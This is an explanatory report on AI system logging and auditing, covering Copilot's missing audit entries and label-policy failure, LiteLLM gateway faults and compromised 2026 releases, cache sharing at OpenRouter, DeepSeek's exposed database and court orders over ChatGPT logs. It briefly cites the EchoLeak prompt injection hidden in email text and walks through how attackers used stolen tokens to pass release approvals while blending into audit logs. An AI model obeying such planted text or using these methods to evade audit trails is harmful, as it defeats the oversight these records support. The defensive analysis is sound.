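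Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. Microsoft's staff began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the report's status had not. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test is good evidence that the fix had arrived, but because it was a single request in one organisation, it is only weak evidence that the fix covers every case.

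heise's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, had already described the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Korman found the same fault 11 months later, so records from that whole period are open to doubt, though no one has shown how often the omissions occurred. The article's headline says Copilot "falsified" logs, which is too strong because nothing suggests that anyone intended the omissions.

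### Why customers received no notice

Security teams use CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, to look up flaws and track repairs. Microsoft told Korman that it would not assign a CVE number because the fix would reach Copilot automatically and customers had nothing to install.

That had once been the usual practice for online services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE number for a cloud vulnerability if customers or others had to act to resolve it. But in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised CVE numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers need to do nothing. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it had rated the fault "important", which is below "critical". He accepts that the decision followed Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees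 with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him it did not plan to inform customers in any other way either.

Microsoft seems to apply the policy to critical flaws. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) lists a CVE number for a vulnerability in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software developers. The vulnerability is rated 10 out of 10 for severity and requires no action from customers.

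Korman's main objection concerns customers' existing logs. The fix corrected new records but did not add the missing file names to old ones. A hospital that relies on the log to show who has seen patients' data would need to reconsider what its past records prove, but it could do so only if someone told it about the fault. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in 2024, cover this situation by encouraging a supplier to publish a vulnerability that could cause significant harm or that requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone else.

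Korman is right that customers with nothing to install may still have something to do. The rule uses the word "should", so Microsoft had some discretion. Secrecy before 17 August was reasonable because publicity could have helped dishonest employees. After the fix, that reason applied only to customers who had not yet received it.

However, the hospital could not have identified which records to doubt from a CVE entry as brief as the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft could have sent a direct notice stating the affected dates and applications, the missing field, and whether it could recover the names from its own systems.

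With that notice, a customer could have searched for Copilot audit records from before 18 August 2025 that named no files. The customer could then have used the message identifiers to find the stored conversations and looked for answers that summarised a document. This would have been slow, and it would have worked only if the customer still had both the audit records and the conversations. A customer that learned of the fault a year later might already have deleted them.

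### When to write the entry

Microsoft has not published the cause of the missing names, so any explanation is an inference from the symptoms. Whether a name was missing depended partly on how the user phrased the request, although Copilot used the file either way. This suggests that the list of resources was compiled after Copilot opened the file, perhaps from the finished answer.

Suppose the ferry company's search component opens the winter plan at 10:14:03 and the model finishes its summary at 10:14:06. If the search component writes the audit entry as it opens the file, the entry will exist regardless of what the summary says. If other code instead builds the entry at 10:14:06 from the sources named in the summary, the entry will omit the plan whenever the summary includes the plan's content without naming it.

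Compiling the list from the answer can make it easier to see where the answer came from, since a search may open 20 files when the answer uses only two. Long lists can also create legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave, which warns that if records show Copilot accessed certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant.

For security, though, it is better to record every file as it is opened and later mark those that contributed to the answer. A lawyer or analyst can then filter the list. If the log contains only the two files named in the answer, nobody can use it to identify the other 18.

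Another gap in Microsoft's logs shows that such repairs need repeated testing. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examines the Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers carried out administrative actions that should appear in the log, according to Microsoft's documentation. Searching the log 24 hours later, they found four kinds of event missing, covering changes to how an agent was shared, authenticated, logged and published.

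Microsoft rated this fault "important" too, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of event appeared in the log. By mid-November two of them were missing again, at least some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth kind of event, but Microsoft replied that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation instead.

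### Labelled emails in Copilot's summaries

The fault of early 2026 affected a different control, the sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", that companies can attach to documents and emails. A label does not always keep content away from Copilot. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that content excluded from Copilot in some Office programs may remain available in Copilot Chat.

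A company can exclude labelled items from Copilot Chat by adding a data loss prevention policy, a set of rules about where sensitive information may go. Microsoft announced the rule for labelled emails in 2025, with a preview in June and general release planned for August. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so it finds only items the user may open. If an item's label matches the rule, Copilot may still list the item as a source but must not use its content.

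Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after Microsoft's fix had reached the author's organisation. The author sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which is the intended result.

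Before the fix, this check failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up these emails despite their labels. Emails in other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft's explanation does not specify whether the software failed to read the label or read it but did not apply the rule.

Whether a policy applies to a labeled file can depend on where the software reads the label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announces that Office programs will pass the label directly to a service that supports Copilot. This extends the policy to files on a user's own device, which it did not previously cover. The email fault could have had a similar cause, with the label unavailable when Copilot needed it, but Microsoft has not confirmed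 this.

The fault may also have exposed incoming messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the two folders. This is plausible because a reply in Sent Items often quotes the message it answers. Copilot could then have summarised a colleague's confidential message from the text quoted in the reply, even though it handled the original in the inbox correctly.

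### Four weeks of alerts

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros. Microsoft issued an alert 13 days later, on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of the alerts, reports that Microsoft had found the error and begun to deploy a fix within three hours of first logging the issue. By 20 February, the fix had reached most but not all affected environments, according to TechInformed (2026).

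This time Microsoft notified customers, but its first alert was easy to misread. Microsoft described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could have taken for a complaint about poor summaries. It would have been clearer to say that a data loss prevention policy was not working. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users.

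Microsoft's public updates do not disclose when the defect began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Office 365 IT Pros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. If it had always existed, Copilot may have been using labelled emails since the summer of 2025, not just since January.

### Permission to read and permission to process

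Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true of what Copilot showed its users, because the emails were in each user's own folders and Copilot searches with that user's permissions. That makes the fault less serious than showing one customer's data to another, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

But access permissions control who may read an email, while the policy controls whether Copilot may use its content. The ferry company's finance director might write a confidential email about job cuts and later ask Copilot for a summary of the week's work. If the summary mentions the cuts and the director pastes it into a team update, the information reaches people who weren't allowed to read the email. The policy exists partly to prevent this sort of accident, even when the person using Copilot is authorised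 to read the email.

Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". For the policies, this is accurate only if it refers to their settings, because customers' rules were still in place but Copilot Chat was not enforcing them for two folders. Microsoft conceded that Copilot's behaviour did not match its design, which excludes protected content. It did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

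In 2025 Copilot could use a file properly and still leave a misleading audit record, because the file's name was missing. In 2026 it ignored confidentiality labels and used emails that the policy barred it from using, but the audit record may have been accurate. If so, customers could use the records to help measure the damage, by searching the weeks before the fix for entries in which Copilot read an email labelled "Confidential" and the policy field was empty.

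Such a search has two weaknesses. First, it relies on the list of resources, the same part of the record that had been incomplete the year before. Second, Microsoft describes the policy field as covering cases where a policy blocked or restricted access, so an empty field could mean that no rule applied to the email, or that a rule applied and the check failed. A more useful record would include the result of the check for every labelled item, the rule's version, and whether Copilot then used the content.

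### Tests that customers can run

Customers can't inspect Copilot's code, but they can test what it does. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends checking how Copilot handles confidential content across emails and documents. The "Project Bunny" test is a good model, with two additions. It should cover every mail folder, and each folder should also contain an unlabelled message about another invented project, to confirm that Copilot can find messages there at all. The results might look like this:

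| Folder | Unlabelled message | Labelled message | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Summarised | Content withheld | The check works |
| Sent Items | Summarised | Summarised | The check fails |
| Drafts | Not found | Not found | None, because Copilot may not have searched the folder |

A test like this could have exposed the fault in minutes in January 2026. The tester has to allow for the policy's known limits. Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The policy does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025.

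Staff can test the audit log by asking Copilot about a set of harmless files in the various ways they normally would and writing down each request. Their list serves as the independent second record, and a day later they compare it with the audit records. Datadog used this method for administrative events.

A few requests are not enough to reveal an intermittent fault. If the log omits a file's name in 5% of cases, independently each time, the formula used earlier for Claude's misrouted messages gives a 40% chance of revealing the fault with ten requests and a 95% chance with 59. Software could send 59 requests every week, which would also help catch faults introduced by updates.

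These tests can't show what happened before they began. A company that first tested its labels in February 2026 could not tell from the results whether Copilot had summarised confidential emails the previous autumn. To find out, it would need reliable audit records from that period or an answer from Microsoft about when the error entered the code.

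## A gateway in the middle: LiteLLM's faults and compromised releases, 2026

A company that uses Copilot depends on Microsoft for the software and most of its records. Running its own gateway lets a company keep more of the evidence itself, but adds a component that can fail or be compromised. Both happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway whose makers publish detailed incident reports.

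### What the gateway holds

LiteLLM accepts requests in one common format and translates them for more than 100 models. If a request fails, LiteLLM can retry it or switch to another deployment (a copy of a model under a particular account or region). In *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one*, Hurier describes an AI gateway as a way to put a company's models and tools under one "identity, policy, and audit surface".

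The ferry company might have accounts with three model providers. It stores the three provider keys in the gateway and gives each team a limited key that works only there:

| Key label | Team | Models allowed | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-9 | Bookings | One Anthropic model | $2,000 |
| K-12 | Programmers | All Anthropic models | $6,000 |
| K-15 | Marketing | One small OpenAI model | $300 |

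Someone who steals K-15 can spend at most $300 a month, and the company can cancel the key without affecting the other teams. A thief who gets into the gateway can take the provider keys, which these limits don't cover.

An update can also change the gateway's rules. According to LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* release notes, the previous version began applying a user's personal budget on top of the team's, and the new version stopped doing so. A programmer who had used up a personal budget could have had requests refused under one version and accepted under the next, without anyone at the company changing a setting.

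In April 2026, according to LiteLLM, brief database failures could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds, long enough for the software supervising it to mark it as failed and shut it down. Every application behind the gateway then lost access to all models, even if the providers were working.

### Encrypted reasoning sent to the wrong account

Some OpenAI models return part of their reasoning as encrypted text, which the application sends back with the next message. Only the organisation whose key produced the encrypted text can use it. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that in February 2026 LiteLLM was spreading requests across deployments without tracking which deployment had produced each piece of encrypted text.

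Suppose the ferry company has two deployments under different organisations, A and B. The first message goes to A and succeeds. If the gateway picks at random, the follow-up has a 50% chance of going to B, which can't decrypt A's text. With four such deployments, the chance of a wrong choice is 75%. The application received an error that the encrypted content "could not be verified", so the fault was visible but intermittent. The provider rejected the request before the model could answer it, so the model did not cause the fault.

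LiteLLM already had an option to send all of a user's requests to one deployment, but this sharply reduced the capacity available to each user. The new fix attaches the deployment's identifier to the encrypted text and uses it to send back to that deployment only the follow-ups that need to go there. Those follow-ups skip the gateway's usual rate limits. The first version of the fix did not cover answers that arrive piece by piece, as they do in many coding tools. LiteLLM corrected this on 3 March.

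### New models refused after a price-list reload

LiteLLM keeps a price list of models for calculating costs, and a separate list of which models belong to each provider. On 23 February, an administrator reloaded the price list to add Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reload updated the prices but not the provider list. The gateway therefore did not recognise the new model as Anthropic's, so a key like K-12, which allows all Anthropic models, didn't work for it.

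Applications received error 401, which normally means that a login or key is not valid. The incident lasted about three hours, according to *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), and during that time the administrator reloaded the list again without success. Existing models continued to work. Claude never received the refused requests, so Anthropic's records would not have included them.

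An earlier price-list fault had the opposite symptoms. On 27 January, a formatting error made the gateway fall back to an old copy of the list for about 20 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026). Every request went through, because the gateway normally uses the price list only after an answer has arrived, but some installations silently stopped tracking the cost of newer models.

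LiteLLM now reports which revision of the price list it has loaded and when. This would have exposed the January fault directly. In February it would have confirmed that the new prices were in place, narrowing the search to other parts of the gateway.

### A repair that broke prompt caching

The July 2026 fault arose from a repair to an earlier problem. In late May, Claude Code started to insert system messages, which carry instructions, in the middle of conversations. Models older than Claude Opus 4.8 reject system messages placed there. Claude Code uses a model's name to work out what it accepts, but some companies had given their models names without a version number, such as "bedrock-claude". Claude Code assumed that these models supported the newest features, so sessions with older models failed partway through.

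One customer solved this by moving the inserted messages to the top of the prompt. LiteLLM adopted the change and released it on 4 July for Invoke, one of two interfaces to Claude on Amazon Bedrock. The errors stopped, but the change undid much of the benefit of prompt caching. It altered the prompt near the start, so the provider had to process the rest again, as with Claude Code's history bug that spring. Here is what happens when Claude Code adds an instruction after turn 20:

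| Request | Order of the text | What the provider can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| As Claude Code wrote it | Tools, system prompt, turns 1–20, new instruction, turn 21 | Everything up to turn 20 |
| As LiteLLM changed it | Tools, system prompt, new instruction, turns 1–20, turn 21 | Tools and system prompt |

LiteLLM found a new instruction about every three turns. Among customers who reported the fault, the cache hit rate fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two to three times (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, *Incident Report*, 2026).

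Those figures fit together reasonably well. Reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal input price, and writing one to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times. If 90% of input tokens come from the cache and the provider writes the rest to it, the average price is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215

times normal. At 45% it is 0.73, and at 25% it is 0.96, so input costs rise 3.4 to 4.5 times. The fault did not change the price of output. If input had made up half the original bill, the whole bill would have risen 2.2 to 2.7 times.

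Each request succeeded and returned a normal answer to the application. Wang and colleagues describe the answers as correct, though they publish no comparison. Moving an instruction could change how a model follows it, but they report no sign that it did. The model's weights were the same, and the fault showed only in the provider's cache counts and the bill.

A customer noticed the extra cost on 6 July and reported it two days later. LiteLLM reproduced the fault the same day and released the fix on 10 July. Its original tests used single-turn conversations, which have no earlier turns to lose from the cache. LiteLLM now runs longer sessions against the real services every week, and the test fails if cache use or spending leaves its normal range. Sessions through Bedrock's other interface still lose cached text, because that interface requires all instructions at the top.

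### The compromised releases of March

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and soon added a second. PyPI blocked both about 40 minutes after the first appeared. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, the code appeared designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and other secrets from the computers that ran it. Many companies keep the keys for their model providers among such secrets.

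FutureSearch, an AI company, describes how the problem was disclosed in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The company was the first to report it to PyPI, initially for version 1.82.8, and added at 12:30 UTC that 1.82.7 was also affected. By 13:03, someone using the project owner's account had closed the public discussion on GitHub and hundreds of bots were flooding it, so customers could not rely on the project's own pages for a warning.

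The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built a release. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the attack on Trivy to 19 March, five days earlier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identify three weaknesses on LiteLLM's side: all build steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the build did not specify a version of Trivy. They found no malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code, so a customer reviewing that code would have seen nothing wrong.

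### The official release of October

LiteLLM then separated its build steps and started signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run packages many companies use. On 21 October attackers compromised another release, and this time LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key to an internal system. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The attackers used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published. The internal system held a GitHub token with the full powers of the organisation's owner, although the system only needed to propose code changes. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how the attackers then obtained two engineers' tokens as well.

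A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any engineer could start one and any other engineer could approve it. The attackers used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. An audit record would have appeared to show two engineers following the rule, because it could identify only the accounts and not who was using them. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers relax the rule themselves, but believe the attackers used separate accounts to attract less attention in the audit logs.

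The package went live at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the copy on PyPI blocked by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 while staff woke the people who had access. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported the stolen tokens and the malicious packages. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the stolen secrets included provider keys stored in the gateway's database.

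### Which controls would have helped

Pinning means naming the exact version of a program to install instead of accepting the newest. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its components. In October, the malicious image was available under the labels "latest" and "main-stable", so customers who trusted either label could have received it. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a label because a hash can't be reassigned to different content.

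A digital signature lets a customer check who produced a release and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but not whether the release is safe. Narrow keys can do only what their task requires. Rotation means replacing keys regularly or after a possible leak.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pins an older version | Avoids both releases | Avoids the release |
| Customer checks signatures | Could have exposed packages from outside the official release system, if LiteLLM had signed its packages | No help, because the official system signed the release |
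| LiteLLM uses narrow keys | Keeps publishing credentials away from the scanner | Keeps owner powers away from the internal system |
| LiteLLM cancels exposed keys at once | Limits later misuse | Blocks the attackers' first step |
| Customer waits a day before updating | Avoids both releases | Avoids the release |

Waiting a day before installing new releases seems to be the easiest protection, since none of the malicious versions stayed available for three hours, but it also delays fixes for security flaws that attackers may already know about. A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but not urgent security fixes. LiteLLM now offers fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly.

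LiteLLM has also signed releases without a stored signing key since 15 November, so attackers can no longer steal one. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attackers controlled what the official system built. Cancelling the exposed key promptly and giving the GitHub token fewer permissions would have helped more.

### Shared credentials at OpenRouter

A gateway can weaken the isolation between customers even when nobody attacks it. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models and normally sends its customers' requests under its own provider accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this affects prompt caches, which providers keep separate for each organisation. It found no sign of cache sharing between accounts that used OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but it found signs of sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter's shared credentials.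 The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

Cache sharing can reveal that another customer recently sent a particular text, which could matter if the text is confidential. This is different from an answer reaching the wrong user. All test requests through Groq were reported as using text cached from the other account, compared with only 4.8% through OpenAI. The study covered one model per provider in late 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey received no further response after granting access.

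Later work suggests the problem is common. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. On OpenRouter, they found sharing for 12 of the 28 model names they tested. They propose keeping each customer's identity attached through to the provider's cache, while still sharing public text such as standard tool descriptions. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

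The providers' isolation worked as designed, but the providers treated OpenRouter as a single customer. A gateway's records therefore need to identify both the customer and the provider account used for each request. If two customers who should be separate always appear under the same account, an auditor can spot the risk without testing the cache.

### Records at the gateway and at the provider

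For each attempt, the gateway should record the team's key label, the model requested, the deployment and provider account chosen, any retry or switch, the limits applied or skipped, and the reason for a refusal. It should also record its own software version, the provider's request identifier, the tokens read from and written to the cache, and hashes of the request before and after translation. In July, comparing those hashes would have shown that LiteLLM was changing the prompts, but not whether a change was harmful.

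Companies have to check that updates don't remove the log fields they use. According to the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.98.0*, roughly 20 fields no longer appear in one of its log exports, including the deployment, the number of retries and the time the gateway received the request. An alert that depends on one of these fields could stop working without producing an error.

Audit records can themselves leak secrets or contribute to outages. LiteLLM reported in March that logs of some safety checks could include customers' keys in readable form. In August it began masking credentials in its records of failed attempts, but a mistake made those records roughly double in size with every retry. A one-kilobyte record would grow to about 34 gigabytes after 25 retries. In September, when a provider and a supporting database failed at the same time, one customer's gateway ran out of memory and went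 down. A cap on the size of each entry would have limited the damage.

A second record at the provider helps because a faulty or compromised gateway may write misleading entries. Comparing the two can narrow down the cause:

| Gateway's record | Provider's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Request refused | No matching request | The gateway's own access rules, as on 23 February |
| Follow-up sent to account B | B rejects text created under A | Routing, as on 24 February |
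| Normal answers, steady use | Cache reads fall and charges rise | A change to the request on its way, as in July |
| No entry | Requests under the company's key | A stolen key, or an application that bypasses the gateway |

The last row may be the most important after a compromise. When the October attackers searched LiteLLM's internal systems, they looked mainly for keys to model providers. A thief with such a key can call the provider directly, and the victim's gateway would not log those calls. The ferry company should compare individual request identifiers where the provider supplies them, because totals can mislead. If 200 of the gateway's 40,000 logged attempts never reached the provider and a thief made 200 requests with the same key, both records would show 40,000.

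## When the log is the danger: DeepSeek's open database and the order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Comparing a gateway's records with a provider's requires two sets of logs, and either can leak. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January onwards, with users' chats in plain text, secret API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. They found it within minutes of starting to look, according to Fortune (2025).

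Wiz says DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz does not say exactly when it was closed, how long it had been open, or whether anyone else had found it. The number of people affected is also unknown. One request can produce many entries, as the ferry company's T-4821 did, so a million entries could come from far fewer conversations.

The exposure was a failure of access control and did not involve DeepSeek's model. Outsiders had full control of the database, so they could have altered or deleted entries as well as read them. Unless DeepSeek had a protected copy for comparison, the log was no longer reliable evidence. A thief might also have used the keys in the log to get into other systems. Recording only a label for each key avoids that risk.

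### The order to keep deleted chats

Four months later, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations joined later (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The newspapers want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and conversation logs are the most direct evidence of how often it does.

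In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked OpenAI whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without a court order. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. As Willison noted, this included temporary chats and the answers that paying customers received through the API.

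At a hearing on 27 May, OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive". Wang answered that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) filed an objection, arguing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He reasoned that some users may want to delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is plausible for someone who used ChatGPT to get a paywalled article, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and OpenAI had to keep those too.

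Wang wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). A random sample of deleted chats could have answered that question with far less data. The court did order sampling, but the results are blacked out in the public version of the newspapers' later brief.

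The two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also save new conversations from accounts linked to 89 web domains chosen by the newspapers, many of which look like news sites. This narrower duty would have been a better starting point, because it covers accounts that the newspapers had a specific reason to examine.

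### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute concerned conversations that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. OpenAI wrote in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. In their brief, the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe an original request for 120 million. The newspapers then accepted OpenAI's proposal of a sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI promised to hand over the whole sample.

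OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from the newspapers' articles and hand over only the matches. In a letter of 14 November 2025, it pointed out that the newspapers' own expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to contain relevant material, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample.

The newspapers rejected the offer. A Times spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order restricted their use. Wang had already agreed in her *Order* of 7 November, writing that OpenAI had failed to explain why these protections were inadequate. She cited a music publishers' case in which Anthropic had to produce five million records. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she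 also thought that chats without any newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

The newspapers had a good reason to want the whole sample. If OpenAI chose the matches, the newspapers would have to trust its search, and a search for exact text misses close paraphrases. But an independent expert could have run the searches on OpenAI's premises and given the lawyers only the relevant chats. That would also have addressed most of OpenAI's objection.

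Removing names does not make a chat anonymous, since a mention of a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job could together identify its writer. Above the Law's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* fairly criticises Wang for treating anonymisation as a complete answer. The protective order is the stronger safeguard because it limits what the lawyers may do with a chat even if they recognise someone in it.

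Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if OpenAI cared about privacy, it would not collect all this data. He was appealing to data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs and delete it when the need ends. His criticism goes a little too far for ordinary chat histories, which many users want to keep, but it applies better to copies made for other purposes. According to the newspapers, OpenAI had assembled a set of 78 million conversations by June 2023 for internal tests. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over that set and another of 10 million, with users' identities protected.

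### Keeping less text

A company can reduce this conflict by deciding what its everyday log needs to contain. Suppose a clerk at the ferry company types, "Move booking 5512 for Marta Silva to Friday, she is in hospital."

| Method | What the everyday log holds | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole message | Nothing |
| Metadata only | clerk-27, 14:02, 18 tokens, system prompt version 31 | The request, so nobody can tell whether it was clear |
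| Redaction | "Move booking [number] for [name] to Friday, she is [health]" | The means to check that the assistant changed the right booking |
| Hash and pointer | Hash 8e41, item 77 in a restricted store | Time spent getting permission, and the text itself once the store deletes it |

Metadata is enough to find many faults in the serving layer. It would have shown the misrouted Claude requests in 2025, when Anthropic's engineers had only limited access to conversations. It would not explain an attack like EchoLeak, because the harmful instruction was in the text of an email. If DeepSeek's log had held only metadata, the exposure would have revealed times and service names but no chats.

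The ChatGPT sample shows how redaction can fail. OpenAI delivered a first version on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", according to the newspapers' brief. The newspapers complained in a letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, that the tool had even removed the web addresses of their own articles. A search for those addresses would have found nothing, whether or not ChatGPT had used the articles.

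OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The two sides could have shortened the delay by first testing the tool on a few hundred invented chats to check that it removed names and health details but kept the article addresses.

### Why a hash may not be anonymous

A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. The same input always produces the same hash, so a person who suspects what a message contained can hash the guess and compare the results. If the ferry company logs a hash of the four-digit booking number alone, an ordinary laptop can hash all 10,000 possible numbers in well under a second. A hash of "yes", a common name or a standard phrase is no safer.

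A keyed hash is better. The company mixes a secret key into the calculation and stores the key away from the log, so someone who steals only the log cannot test guesses. Anyone with the key still can, so the records are not anonymous to the company. The disadvantage is that an outside auditor needs the key, or help from someone who has it, to confirm a match.

Hashing identifiers can also break the links between records. Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports the newspapers' claim that OpenAI made it harder to follow a particular conversation through its systems by hashing the identifier numbers in the sample. A restricted table matching the old identifiers to the new ones would let an approved investigator restore those links.

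### Short retention and its effect on evidence

Deleting text after a short period limits how much a leak or a court order can expose. OpenAI described its retention rules in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which it last updated in October 2025:

| OpenAI service | Normal retention | Affected by the May 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
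| ChatGPT Team | Users decide; OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; customers control some other stored content | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI stores no inputs or outputs | No |

Legal duties can extend these retention periods, as the order to keep ChatGPT conversations did. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic's default for business customers in 2025 was also 30 days.

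Keeping logs for 30 days is often not long enough when a fault raises no alarm. In 2025, Anthropic started repairing Claude's routing error 30 days after the error began, so under a strict 30-day limit it would have started deleting the first affected answers that same day. A company that must keep logs for at least six months under the EU's rules for high-risk systems cannot rely on a model supplier's 30-day log and has to keep its own.

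Extending the retention period after an incident helps only if someone notices the incident before the records are deleted. The extension should also be limited to the relevant records. If the ferry company discovers that prompt version 32 caused wrong bookings, it can keep the conversations that used version 32 and let the others expire on schedule. It should copy the version 32 conversations at once, before the normal deletion program removes them.

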